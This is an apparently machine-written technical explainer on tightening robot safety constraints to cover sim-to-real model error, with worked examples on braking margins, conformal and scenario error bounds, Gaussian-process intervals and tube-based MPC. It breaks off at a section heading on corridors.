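# Constraint tightening and safety margins for robots trained or planned in simulation

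## Why do limits that hold in simulation break on the robot?

Constraint tightening is a way to keep a robot within its safety limits when its controller was developed in simulation. Engineers give the planner or training program a stricter limit than the robot has to meet, leaving a margin for the differences between how the simulated and real robots move. The technique applies to distances, joint angles, torques and contact forces, and to running totals such as the number of unsafe moments allowed during a task.

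Suppose a wheeled robot drives straight at a wall, must stop at least 0.5 m from it, and brakes as hard as its tyres allow. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor, and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. Suppose also that the simulator uses $\mu = 0.6$, so the robot needs 0.19 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. If the task rewards getting close, the best plan in simulation is to brake 0.69 m from the wall. If the real floor has $\mu = 0.4$, the robot needs 0.29 m and stops 0.40 m from the wall, 10 cm too close. With a limit of 0.6 m in the planner, it would have braked at 0.79 m and stopped just over 0.5 m from the wall.

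In this example, the rule about the wall is a constraint. The simulated robot with friction 0.6 is the nominal model, the model without disturbances that the planner or simulator uses to predict the robot's behavior. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the robot's predicted and actual behavior, here 10 cm of stopping distance. The margin is how much stricter the planner's limit is than the real one. If $h(x)$ is the distance to the wall when the robot is in state $x$ (its position and speed), the robot must satisfy $h(x) \ge 0.5$ and the planner uses $h(x) \ge 0.5 + m$, where $m$ is the margin.

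The 10 cm builds up from much smaller errors. Control engineers write the real robot as the nominal model $f$ plus an error:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + w_k$$

Here $u_k$ is the command at step $k$ and $w_k$ is the one-step prediction error. If the controller runs 50 times a second, $w_k$ in the braking example is about 4 cm/s in speed and less than half a millimetre in position. The robot takes about nineteen steps to stop, and by then its position is 10 cm off the prediction. A disturbance bound is a number or set meant to contain $w_k$. It covers one step, but the limit applies to the whole motion, so the bound is not yet a margin.

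### Sources of the gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap between simulation and reality to dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Ground robots meet debris and patches of different friction, which simulators usually leave out or replace with simple random noise. A drop in battery voltage lowers the torque available at the joints, so a fast movement falls short. Motors respond late, and hidden filters in the firmware alter the commands. *Physical AI* (2026) adds two causes that are easier to miss: training may not cover the situations the robot meets, and the simulator's test of success may pass an outcome that would fail in reality. Any of these errors grows in closed loop, because each new command responds to a state that already differs from the simulated one.

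Only some errors can make a robot break a limit. If the real floor had $\mu = 0.8$, the wheeled robot would stop 5 cm further out than planned and stay within its limits. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety, and so is task success. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to a command. Aljalbout and colleagues separately define a policy's performance gap as the difference between its expected reward in simulation and in reality. That gap can be close to zero while the robot breaks a limit. As *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out, a policy may place objects as accurately as before and still exceed its force limits.

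*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports such failures on hardware. It trained policies purely in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, then ran each policy in five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. The car's cost covered hitting obstacles, weighted by the car's kinetic energy, and leaving the arena. The Go1's cost counted every time step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its angle limit. Policies from a standard training method kept the total cost within its limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. The car often shot past its target. Its training model ignored the forces between tyre and ground, so it is the closest real counterpart to the wall example. The trials are too few to show how common such failures are.

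### Optimised behaviour ends up at the limit

A hand-written rule that stops the robot a full metre from the wall would still work with the wrong friction value. An optimiser removes that slack, because a plan that stops at 0.59 m scores higher than one that stops at 0.60 m, and so on down to the limit at 0.50 m. Whenever the score keeps improving towards a limit, the constraint is binding and the best permitted plan lies exactly on it, so any error in the harmful direction breaks the limit. If the robot is as likely to stop too late as too early, it breaks the limit in about half of its runs, and a more accurate simulator makes these violations smaller but no less frequent.

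*Sensitivity-based dynamic performance assessment for model predictive control with Gaussian noise* (2022) describes the same effect for controllers whose best steady state lies on a boundary. One remedy it considers is back-off, a form of constraint tightening that moves the boundary inward. Back-off works well there for controllers that optimise an economic cost directly, but less well for those that steer towards a fixed set-point, because a lasting offset from the set-point drives the state away from the adjusted boundary again.

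Optimisation does harm in another way too, by searching. Suppose ten policies are equally good in reality and the simulator scores each with a random error. The policy with the highest score is probably the one with the largest error in its favour. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) named this the simulation optimization bias:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\theta \hat J(\theta)\big] \ge \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta)\big]$$

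Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\hat J$ its score in a sample of simulators and $J$ its true score. The inequality holds even if the errors average out to zero. Six years later, Aljalbout and colleagues still warned of policies that do well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases. The 2019 result concerns reward, but the same reasoning applies to limits. Among policies that seem to barely meet a limit, the search favours those whose violations the simulator understates.

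### Planning and training under constraints

Model predictive control (MPC) keeps the optimiser running on the robot. At every control step it starts from the current state estimate, plans a short trajectory with the nominal model, applies only the first input of that plan, and repeats. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a work on the control of buildings, uses a problem of the form

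$$\min_u \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(\ell_j + \rho\, c_j\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{j+1} = f(z_j, u_j, d_j)$$

with the inputs $u_j$ confined to a permitted range. Here $z_j$ is the state that the nominal model $f$ predicts $j$ steps ahead, and $d_j$ is a forecast of outside disturbances. The term $\ell_j$ is the cost of the task at that step, $c_j$ measures how far the prediction violates the constraint, and $\rho$ weights that violation. If $\rho$ is large enough, the plan respects the constraint exactly whenever some plan can. But $c_j$ depends on predicted states, so the constraint applies to the predicted robot.

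Replanning at every step corrects part of the error because each plan starts from where the robot is. It would not have helped the robot at the wall, because by the time the state estimate shows that the robot is slowing too little, a few steps later, the tyres are already at their limit and no plan can meet the 0.5 m limit. The robot has left the feasible region, the set of starting states from which the planning problem has a solution.

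Reinforcement learning does its optimising beforehand. A program adjusts a policy by trial and error, usually in simulation, so as to collect as much reward as possible. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) it must also keep a second total, the cost, below a limit. As and colleagues write this as

$$\max_\pi J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_p(\pi) \le d$$

The policy is trained to maximise reward while keeping expected cost at most $d$. $J$ and $C$ are the expected sums of reward and cost that policy $\pi$ collects, with later steps counting somewhat less, and the subscript $p$ is the dynamics. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this form to its similarity to the reward objective. The limit can break on the robot because training enforces it under the simulator's dynamics, whereas the robot has to meet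 it under the real ones. A trained policy also does not solve a constrained problem as it runs, so nothing on the robot enforces the limit unless engineers add a separate safety filter.

Most developers answer the sim-to-real gap with domain randomization: they train in many simulated copies of the robot whose physical parameters, such as friction or mass, they draw at random. The constraint then becomes

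$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\, C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi) \le d$$

where $\xi$ is one draw of the parameters, $\hat p_\xi$ the simulator with those parameters, and $\mu$ (here no longer friction) the distribution of the draws. This limits an average over simulators. Let the cost limit be 10, and let a policy cost 5 in eight simulators and 25 in the other two. The average is 9 and training accepts the policy, yet a real robot that resembles the last two will run up a cost of 25.

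The real robot may also differ from all the simulated copies. As and colleagues widened the range of the car's throttle parameter in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, then tested the policies in a more realistic simulator that includes tyre forces. The policies still broke the limit, as one would expect if no throttle setting can make up for a missing tyre model. As and colleagues also construct a small example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality but the policy is still unsafe.

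Robust training uses the worst case instead of the average. The framework behind *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) trains a policy on the worst dynamics model within a plausible set, but the real robot's dynamics still have to lie inside that set. According to As and colleagues, such methods are rare in practice because they usually require large changes to existing training software.

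### Limits at every instant and limits on a total

A robot's distance to the wall and the torque on each joint must stay within their limits at every moment. The cost limit in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) applies only to the total cost, averaged over runs. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the first kind of constraint instantaneous and the second cumulative.

A robot can stay within a limit on total cost and still violate a constraint badly at one instant. On the Go1, each step with a joint beyond the 75% mark adds 1 to the cost, however far beyond it the joint goes. An average cost of 10 per run could mean ten such steps in every run, or a hundred in one run out of ten and none in the rest. A strict limit at every instant is hard to guarantee because, as *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) explains, where chance plays a part, the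 cost at each step is a random variable and may have no upper bound. Designers therefore ask for the limit to hold with high probability.

A limit that must hold at every step can be rewritten as a limit on a cumulative total. *FISAR* (2020) counts 1 for every step that breaks the limit and requires the sum to be at most zero. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, require only that the robot stay in its safe set for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their safe set is the set of states the robot is allowed to be in, whether or not the controller can keep it there. They show that a cumulative constraint guarantees this probability if it keeps the expected number of unsafe steps per episode at or below $\delta$.

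The converse is false, because a policy can satisfy the direct constraint and still violate the cumulative one. Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and a policy spends 100 steps in an unsafe state in one episode out of a hundred. It stays safe in 99% of episodes, more than the required 95%, but its expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 1, twenty times what the cumulative version allows. Mestres and colleagues still trained with a cumulative version because the direct one tended to stall learning, possibly due to its sparse signal.

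The two kinds of limit need different margins. For a limit at every instant, the margin has the units of the limit (metres, newton-metres) and has to cover the largest deviation during the motion. Tube-based MPC computes it by bounding how far one-step errors can carry the robot from its plan. For a limit on a total, the margin has the units of the total and has to cover the difference between the expected totals in simulation and in reality. That difference depends on where the policy takes the robot and how long the robot stays there. A 10 cm position error adds nothing to the total on an open floor, but beside an obstacle it can cause a long run of unsafe steps.

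### What a margin needs

A margin is based on a measured error, usually the residual, which is the difference between the state the model predicted and the state that followed. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) combines model mismatch and outside disturbance into one "total disturbance" and uses residuals to set a bound on it that is deliberately somewhat too large. The limits held in every trial, but the trials were in simulation, with an artificially perturbed model in place of a real machine.

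A safety margin has to account for the errors that occur on the robot. Mestres and colleagues prove that a particular margin on the training constraint is enough to satisfy it with high probability, but their margin covers the errors that come from estimating cost with biased estimators and a finite number of simulated runs. It does not cover the sim-to-real gap, which they handle by randomizing friction and other parameters.

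The next ingredient is a rule that turns the error into a stricter limit. For the wheeled robot it follows from the braking formula:

$$m = \frac{v^2}{2g}\left(\frac{1}{\mu_{\text{real}}} - \frac{1}{\mu_{\text{sim}}}\right)$$

At the lowest friction measured on the real floors, the required margin is 0.10 m at 1.5 m/s and 0.38 m at 3 m/s, so a fixed margin is safe only up to the speed it was computed for.

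Safety margins are sometimes chosen by trial and error. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026), a 2 cm limit on the movement of robot grippers kept the force below 30 N in simulation, but the same policy could squeeze too hard on the real robot because of a structural difference in the hardware. The researchers cut the limit to 1.5 cm and 1 cm and trained the existing policy for another 200,000 steps, which prevented damage on the real system. The margin worked, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of the reduction was necessary or what limit to choose for a different part.

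Finally, the robot must still be able to do its task under the stricter limit. A robot 0.3 m wide that must keep 0.5 m from both walls of a 1.4 m corridor has 10 cm of sideways freedom. Adding a 0.1 m margin on each side would take 20 cm, so the planner would find no path. Learned policies have the same problem. The safety guarantee of As and colleagues depends on some policy satisfying the stricter training problem. If none does, the only alternatives they see are a better simulator or careful learning on the real robot.

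## How is model error measured and turned into a bound?

In the example of the robot at the wall, the only model error was a wrong friction coefficient. On a real machine, friction, motor delay and battery voltage all act at once, and engineers rarely know how much each contributes, so they measure the combined effect. They give the robot and the nominal model the same command from the same state, record how far apart the two end up, and repeat this across the situations the robot will meet. They then use a statistical rule to turn the recorded differences into a disturbance bound.

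### Running the robot and the model side by side

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, carried out the whole procedure on two machines: a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a remote-access test bed at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. Both had to steer around obstacles, so the state that mattered was position on the floor and heading. The quadruped's leg joints did not appear in the model at all. For both machines the nominal model was a unicycle, a point that moves forward at a commanded speed $v$ and turns at a commanded rate $\omega$:

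$$\hat x_{j+1} = \hat x_j + \Delta t \begin{bmatrix} v\cos\theta \\ v\sin\theta \\ \omega \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $\hat x$ holds the two position coordinates and the heading $\theta$. On the quadruped, an existing walking controller running at 1 kHz turned the speed and turning commands into leg movements. The effects of anything left out of the state become model error. For example, two walks that begin at the same position and heading can end in different places because different feet were on the ground.

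Model error has to be measured over one step of the planner's model, because error grows with time. The quadruped's model advanced 0.1 s per step, so the researchers compared its prediction with the robot's state after 100 ticks of the walking controller. The Robotarium model advanced 0.033 s per step, the same as the robot's control step.

For each sample, they drew a random position in the test area, drove the robot to within 0.1 m of it, stopped, and recorded the state. They then applied a random command from the permitted range and compared the robot's state one model step later with the model's prediction. The command ran for longer than one model step, about 1.7 s on the Robotarium and 1 s on the quadruped, so that successive samples would be independent. Each prediction started from the robot's measured state, so the recorded error is for a single step and excludes drift accumulated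 over a run.

These records also include sensor error. If position readings are off by up to 5 mm, a perfect model can still appear to be off by 1 cm, because the starting point and the result are both measured and their errors can add.

### The largest error seen

The simplest rule takes the largest of the $N$ recorded errors as the bound. Let $q$ be the size of error that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all cases exceeds. The largest recorded error falls below $q$ only if all $N$ of them do, and for independent samples that happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The largest recorded error therefore covers at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases with confidence

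$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

The fraction $1-\varepsilon$ is the share of future errors that stay within the bound. The confidence is how often the procedure would produce such a bound if repeated with fresh samples. Akella and colleagues derive the formula from scenario optimization, which enforces a constraint on a random sample of cases instead of on every possible case.

The largest of 600 errors on the Robotarium was 0.198, so with 95% confidence at least 99.5% of errors are no larger than that ($0.995^{600} \approx 0.05$). On the quadruped, the largest of 100 errors bounds at least 97% of errors with the same confidence. The researchers collected 2,400 samples on the Robotarium but used only the first 600 for the bound. The 99.5% level estimated from the full set was below 0.198, as the formula predicts. They did not make this check on the quadruped.

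The reported bound, 0.198, has no single unit because it combines position error in metres with heading error in radians. The test commands went up to 0.2 m/s forward and $\pi$ rad/s of turning, which moves the model 7 mm and turns it 0.10 rad per step. A position error of 0.198 m would have required the robot to travel at about 6 m/s, so the largest error was almost certainly in heading, or else a glitch in the position measurement. As a single number, though, the bound also allows position errors of nearly 20 cm in one step. A planner that has to keep a distance from obstacles would do better with one bound in metres and another in radians.

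The next stage added the measured error to the simulator. At each step the program drew a random vector $d_j$ no longer than the bound $\Lambda_N$ and added it to the model's prediction:

$$\tilde x_{j+1} = \hat f(\tilde x_j, \hat u_j) + d_j, \qquad \|d_j\| \le \Lambda_N$$

The researchers then tested controllers on this enlarged model with random obstacle layouts. The Robotarium layouts had ten fixed obstacles and three moving robots, and the quadruped's had five fixed obstacles. A run with a collision scored $-1$, and any other run scored the distance covered towards a goal within 200 steps. The formula for the largest error also applies to the lowest score. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of new runs will match or beat the lowest score from 300 random runs. If that score is positive, at least 99% of runs in the enlarged model are free of collisions, with the same confidence.

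For each robot, the researchers tried at least ten sets of controllers before settling on one. Repeated attempts weaken the 95% confidence, because each additional candidate could pass by luck. In effect, the researchers guarded against this by testing the final controllers in 20,000 more simulated runs, and the results agreed with the 99% figure. The controllers then ran on the hardware without any tuning and succeeded in 40 further random tests on the Robotarium and 10 on the quadruped.

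### From one step to a whole run

The 99.5% applies to one step, and a simulated run lasted up to 200. If the errors at different steps were independent, the chance that none of them exceeded the bound would be $0.995^{200}$, or 37%. A better chance requires many more samples:

| Share of steps the bound covers | Samples needed for 95% confidence | Chance of no exceedance in 200 independent steps |
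|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99 | 0.2% |
| 99.5% | 598 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 82% |
| 99.975% | 11,982 | 95% |

Real errors are not independent. On a slippery patch, a robot's error may exceed the bound many steps in a row and then not again all day. As a result, more runs stay within the bound throughout than the table suggests, but the runs that do exceed it do so at more steps. Without the assumption of independence, the only general method is the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure at each step. Here it gives 200 × 0.5% = 100%, which guarantees nothing.

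An error beyond the bound need not cause a collision. In 200 steps the quadruped would on average exceed its 97% bound six times, yet it completed all ten of its runs. Most steps happen far from any obstacle, and feedback corrects part of an error before it can cause a collision. The completed runs suggest that the controller works well, but they are weak evidence about whether the bound was right.

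The enlarged model is also easier than reality in one respect, because it draws a new random error at each step and the errors partly cancel. In the braking example, all nineteen errors pushed the robot towards the wall. A controller could pass the random test and still fail against errors of the same size that all act in one direction, which is why robust planning methods assume the worst permitted error at every step.

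The hardware tests are also few. After $n$ runs without a failure, any failure rate up to $1-0.05^{1/n}$ is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. This limit is 26% for ten runs and 7% for forty. Confirming a 99% success rate on hardware would take about 300 runs without a failure, which is roughly the number of runs the method was meant to avoid.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the distribution the samples came from. Each sample began after the robot had stopped near a random point, while in a real run commands change as the robot moves. A different floor also changes the errors. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), the same three researchers measured the gap for a Unitree A1 quadruped in several environments. The gap differed enough to tell the environments apart, so a bound from one can't simply be reused in another.

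### Quantiles with a conformal correction

One freak measurement can set the largest-error bound, and more data can only raise it. A quantile ignores the worst few errors. The obvious choice, the 95th smallest of 100 errors, covers slightly too little on average: 95/101, or 94% of new cases. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for putting error bounds on any predictor, corrects this by going up the list a little. With $n$ errors in order of size and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the bound is the error at rank

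$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For 100 errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is the 96th smallest error. If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined order, so it lands at or below place $k$ with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. This holds for any error distribution and any model quality, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new errors would be just as probable in any other order.

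The rank can't be larger than $n$, so $\alpha$ must be at least $1/(n+1)$. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) states this condition for a robot that balances on a ball, where the errors are in the predicted movements of nearby obstacles. A 95% bound needs at least 19 measurements and a 99.5% bound at least 199.

That is a third of the 598 in the table because the two guarantees mean different things. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibrations an engineer might have done. The largest of 199 errors covers 99.5% of cases on average, but any one such calibration has a $0.995^{199}$ chance, again about 37%, of covering less. Someone who calibrates a robot once and then relies on the bound for months has reason to prefer the guarantee with a stated confidence, or to choose a smaller $\alpha$ than the application seems to need.

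Exchangeability is also harder to satisfy for a robot than in most applications, because the controller decides which states the robot visits. Even the margin changes those states, because a robot with stricter limits takes different routes, on which nobody has measured the errors. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which plans with a model learned from camera images, addresses this by calibrating on random runs with varied starting states and goals, and by requiring the planner to stay inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states. This keeps the robot near the calibration data, but the guarantee still assumes that errors under the controller are exchangeable with those in calibration.

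*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) uses a conformal bound on model error that varies with state and command, and other methods update their bounds while the robot operates. When no robot is available for measurements, disagreement between randomized simulators can substitute for measured error.

### Errors several steps ahead

A planner that looks twenty steps ahead needs to know how far the robot may be from the plan at each of them. One way to find out is to carry the one-step bound forward. If the model magnifies a difference between two states by at most a factor $L$ per step (its Lipschitz constant), a one-step error of at most $\bar w$ grows after $j$ steps to at most

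$$\bar w \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} L^i$$

With $L = 1.1$, the estimate is 16 times $\bar w$ after ten steps and 57 times after twenty. It is safe but usually far too large, because it assumes that every error is as big as possible and that the model amplifies each one fully.

Measuring the error at each prediction step avoids this calculation. Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) did this for the heating of a simulated apartment building in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, and the procedure would be the same for a robot. They let a learned model predict several steps ahead without correction, recorded the largest temperature error in any of eight zones at each step, and applied the conformal rank to each step separately, with $\alpha = 0.01$. The margins for their MPC controller were 1.12, 1.63, 2.04 and 2.35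 °C for predictions 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead. If the first step's error had added up over all four steps, the last margin would have been 4.49 °C.

Tightening by these margins cut the controller's temperature violations in a simulated winter week from 15.3 to 0.09 degree-hours. It also narrowed the planner's permitted range an hour ahead from 19–24 °C to 21.35–21.65 °C. A margin above 2.5 °C would leave no permitted temperatures. Xu and colleagues also trained 80 versions of a controller together with its prediction model. With four prediction steps, 76 versions still had a permitted range at every step, compared with 35 for six steps and 4 for eight. More versions kept a permitted range when training gave more weight to multi-step accuracy.

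Each of these margins holds with 99% probability on its own, which is a weaker guarantee than 99% probability that they all hold together. *Safe-Ballbot* gives the standard correction, which is to calibrate each of the $N$ prediction steps at a miss rate of $\alpha/N$, where $\alpha$ is the overall miss rate. With twenty steps and $\alpha = 0.05$, the miss rate per step is 0.0025, which requires at least 399 measurements and gives larger margins. Xu and colleagues claim their guarantee only for the first step, because their controller carries out one step and then plans again. The later margins still affect the plan that the first step comes from.

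Margins can also be computed from recorded disturbances. *Data-driven Tube-Based Stochastic Predictive Control* (Kerz, Teutsch and colleagues, 2021) uses sampled disturbance sequences to calculate how far the system would deviate from its plan, then chooses for each prediction step the loosest limit that would have held in all but a set number of the samples. Errors that tend to cancel therefore produce smaller margins than errors that add up. The method applies to linear systems and needs recorded or estimated disturbances and a known bound on their size. It treats sensor noise separately and allows for its worst case. So far it has been tested only in a simulation.

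Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, go further and count a whole run as one measurement. A planning problem in their sense consists of a start, a goal, a set of obstacles and a time limit. For each calibration problem they take command sequences that solve it in the nominal model, execute them on the true system, and record the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any moment:

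$$R = \max_{\text{sequences}} \; \max_t \; \|x_t - \hat x_t\|$$

The conformal quantile of these numbers, $\hat q_\alpha$, is the margin. The planner must keep the predicted robot at least $\hat q_\alpha$ inside the free space throughout and finish at least $\hat q_\alpha$ inside the goal region. If it finds such a plan, the real robot completes the task with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This bound covers the whole task, so there is no need to combine probabilities across steps.

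One drawback is that a run of several hundred steps yields a single data point. The margin is also constant throughout the run, so it is wider than necessary early on, when the robot has hardly drifted. Because the robot executes the planned commands without feedback, the margin includes drift that a tracking controller would have removed. The proof takes the worst case over every command sequence that solves a problem. Natraj and colleagues can test only a finite number of them, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

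They stress that their probability is an average over planning problems, so it may not hold for each one. If 5% of the problems involve a wet floor and the robot fails on all of them, a 95% guarantee can still be true.

### Gaussian-process intervals

Conformal bounds say nothing about a particular state, only about cases on average. Gaussian-process regression estimates the error at each state and command, including those that nobody has tried. It treats the errors at nearby points as related, with a function called the kernel setting how quickly the relation fades with distance. From the measurements it computes an estimate $\mu(z)$ of the error at a point $z$ (a state and a command together) and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$ that is small near the data and grows away from them. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) was an early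 use of this on the model error itself. If $g(z)$ is the true error, the bound has the form

$$|g(z) - \mu(z)| \le \beta\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta$$

The interval holds for all $z$ at once with a single probability, which doesn't fall as the run gets longer, so this avoids the 37% problem. The interval covers only the systematic part of the error, so random disturbances at each step still need a separate allowance.

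The factor $\beta$ decides how wide the interval is. In their work on quadruped gaits, Akella and colleagues use, at measurement $i$,

$$\beta_i = B + R\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det\left((1+\tfrac{2}{i})I + K_i\right)}}{\delta}}$$

$K_i$ contains the kernel's values for every pair of measured points, and $R$ bounds the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than a Gaussian's. $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $g$ in the space of functions that the kernel generates, which roughly limits how complicated the error may be. The guarantee depends on $B$, which someone has to supply.

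The method's main weakness is that it relies on an assumed bound $B$ on the RKHS norm. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently have no way to derive $B$ from what they usually know about a machine, and numerical experiments with too small a value produced significant safety violations. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, finds it unclear how anyone could verify the assumption from data, and notes that users often just multiply the standard deviation by a constant. This may work well, but it is a rule of thumb without proof. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes estimating the norm from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as samples are added. This estimate is still reliable only if nothing unusual happens between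 the samples.

Akella and colleagues applied the method to a score for a whole run, such as the robot's smallest clearance from an obstacle, rather than to the error in the state. They searched the test conditions for the lowest expected score in simulation, and then for the largest expected difference between simulated and real scores. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower limit on the real robot's worst expected score. If the simulator's worst expected clearance were 0.30 m and the largest difference 0.12 m, the real robot's expected clearance would be at least 0.18 m under any of the test conditions. Because this is a limit on the average, the robot can come closer to an obstacle in an individual run.

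Another way to cover the space between samples is to limit how quickly the error can change. If it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and no point is further than $r$ from a sample, the error anywhere is at most the largest recorded error plus $Lr$. Razani (2026), in *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems*, proves a bound of this kind from regression residuals, sample spacing and Lipschitz constants. The system was simulated without measurement noise, and 1,500 samples were enough to recover its equations almost exactly. On a robot, the spacing is a serious obstacle, because with three state variables and two commands, halving it takes 32 times as many samples.

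One reason to measure model error against a better simulator is that samples are easy to collect. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) trains a neural network to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a high-fidelity simulator, and claims a guarantee for the entire state space. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) shows a flaw in an earlier bound that ignored the simulator's randomness. A controller designed with that bound collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The paper's new bound covers the difference between the model and the simulator's average next state, so the scatter around that average still matters for safety. Neither paper's bound includes the remaining gap between the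 simulator and the robot.

### Sets consistent with the data

If engineers know a firm limit on the noise, they can bound the model error without using probabilities. Suppose a joint's speed follows $v_{k+1} = a v_k + w_k$, where $a$ is unknown and $|w_k|$ never exceeds 0.02 rad/s. If the joint goes from 1.0 to 0.83 rad/s in one step, $a$ must lie between 0.81 and 0.85. If it then goes from 2.0 to 1.64 rad/s, $a$ must lie between 0.81 and 0.83. From 3.0 rad/s, the next speed must be between 2.41 and 2.51 rad/s, including the noise. More data can only narrow the range of $a$ and so tighten this bound, whereas they can only raise the largest error seen.

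*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) does the same with matrices. From noisy recordings, it computes a set containing every model consistent with the data, including the true one, and then uses all of those models at once to compute which states the robot could reach. This replaces both the one-step bound and its propagation. Wang and Angeli (2026), in *Tube-Based Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Systems With Noisy Data*, compute the tightened limits for a predictive controller directly from such sets. Their systems are linear, but with coefficients that change with a signal, which the controller has to know in advance over its planning horizon. They tested the method only numerically, on an oscillator.

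These guarantees hold with certainty if the noise limit and the form of the model are right. Data can sometimes show that one of these assumptions is wrong. If the joint later went from 1.0 to 0.90 rad/s, $a$ would have to be at least 0.88, which contradicts the earlier measurements, so either the noise is larger than 0.02 or the joint does not behave linearly. Consistent data don't prove the assumptions, though, because a noise limit that is too small can go undetected until a larger disturbance arrives.

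## How does tube-based MPC turn an error bound into a stricter limit?

Carrying a disturbance bound forward through the model alone usually gives margins too large to use, because the calculation leaves out feedback from the tracking controller, which keeps steering a real robot back towards the plan. Tube-based MPC includes this correction. Engineers calculate how far the robot can stray from the plan while the tracking controller is running, and tighten the planner's limits by that distance. The tube is the region around the plan in which the robot then stays.

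### Separating the plan from the error

The standard derivation uses a linear model, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command. Sieber, Zanelli and colleagues (2021), in *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC*, write the real robot as

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k) + w(k), \qquad w(k) \in \mathcal{W}$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ form the nominal model, and the set $\mathcal{W}$ is the disturbance bound. The planner works with an imaginary robot that has no disturbances, with state $z$ and command $v$:

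$$z(k+1) = A\,z(k) + B\,v(k)$$

The real robot receives the planned command plus a correction proportional to its distance from the plan:

$$u(k) = v(k) + K\big(x(k) - z(k)\big)$$

The matrix $K$ is the tracking controller, which engineers usually fix before the robot runs. Let $e = x - z$ be the error. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

$$e(k+1) = (A + BK)\,e(k) + w(k)$$

The planned command $v$ has cancelled out, so the error follows the same equation whatever the robot is doing. Engineers can therefore compute the tube once, in advance, and use it for every plan.

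If the error starts at zero, it is $w(0)$ after one step and $(A+BK)w(0) + w(1)$ after two. After $i$ steps it lies somewhere in the set

$$\mathcal{F}_i = \mathcal{W} \oplus (A+BK)\mathcal{W} \oplus \dots \oplus (A+BK)^{i-1}\mathcal{W}$$

where $\oplus$ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. If $K$ makes the powers of $A+BK$ shrink to zero, each term is eventually smaller than the last and the sets approach a finite limit, $\Omega$. An error inside $\Omega$ stays inside it under any sequence of disturbances from $\mathcal{W}$. Control engineers call a set with this property robust positively invariant, and $\Omega$ is the smallest one.

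Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of states in which the robot must stay. Its real state is $z + e$, so the planner has to keep $z$ where every error in $\mathcal{F}_i$ still leaves the robot inside $\mathcal{X}$. The notation for this smaller set is $\mathcal{X} \ominus \mathcal{F}_i$. For a single limit of the form $h^\top x \le b$, it amounts to

$$h^\top z_i \;\le\; b - \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}_i} h^\top e$$

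The last term is the margin. It depends on the direction $h$, so a robot that drifts more sideways than forwards needs a larger margin from the walls beside it than from the wall ahead. The commands also need a margin, because the robot receives $v + Ke$, not $v$. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out, the planner must choose $v$ from $\mathcal{U} \ominus K\mathcal{F}_i$.

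### The margin in a corridor

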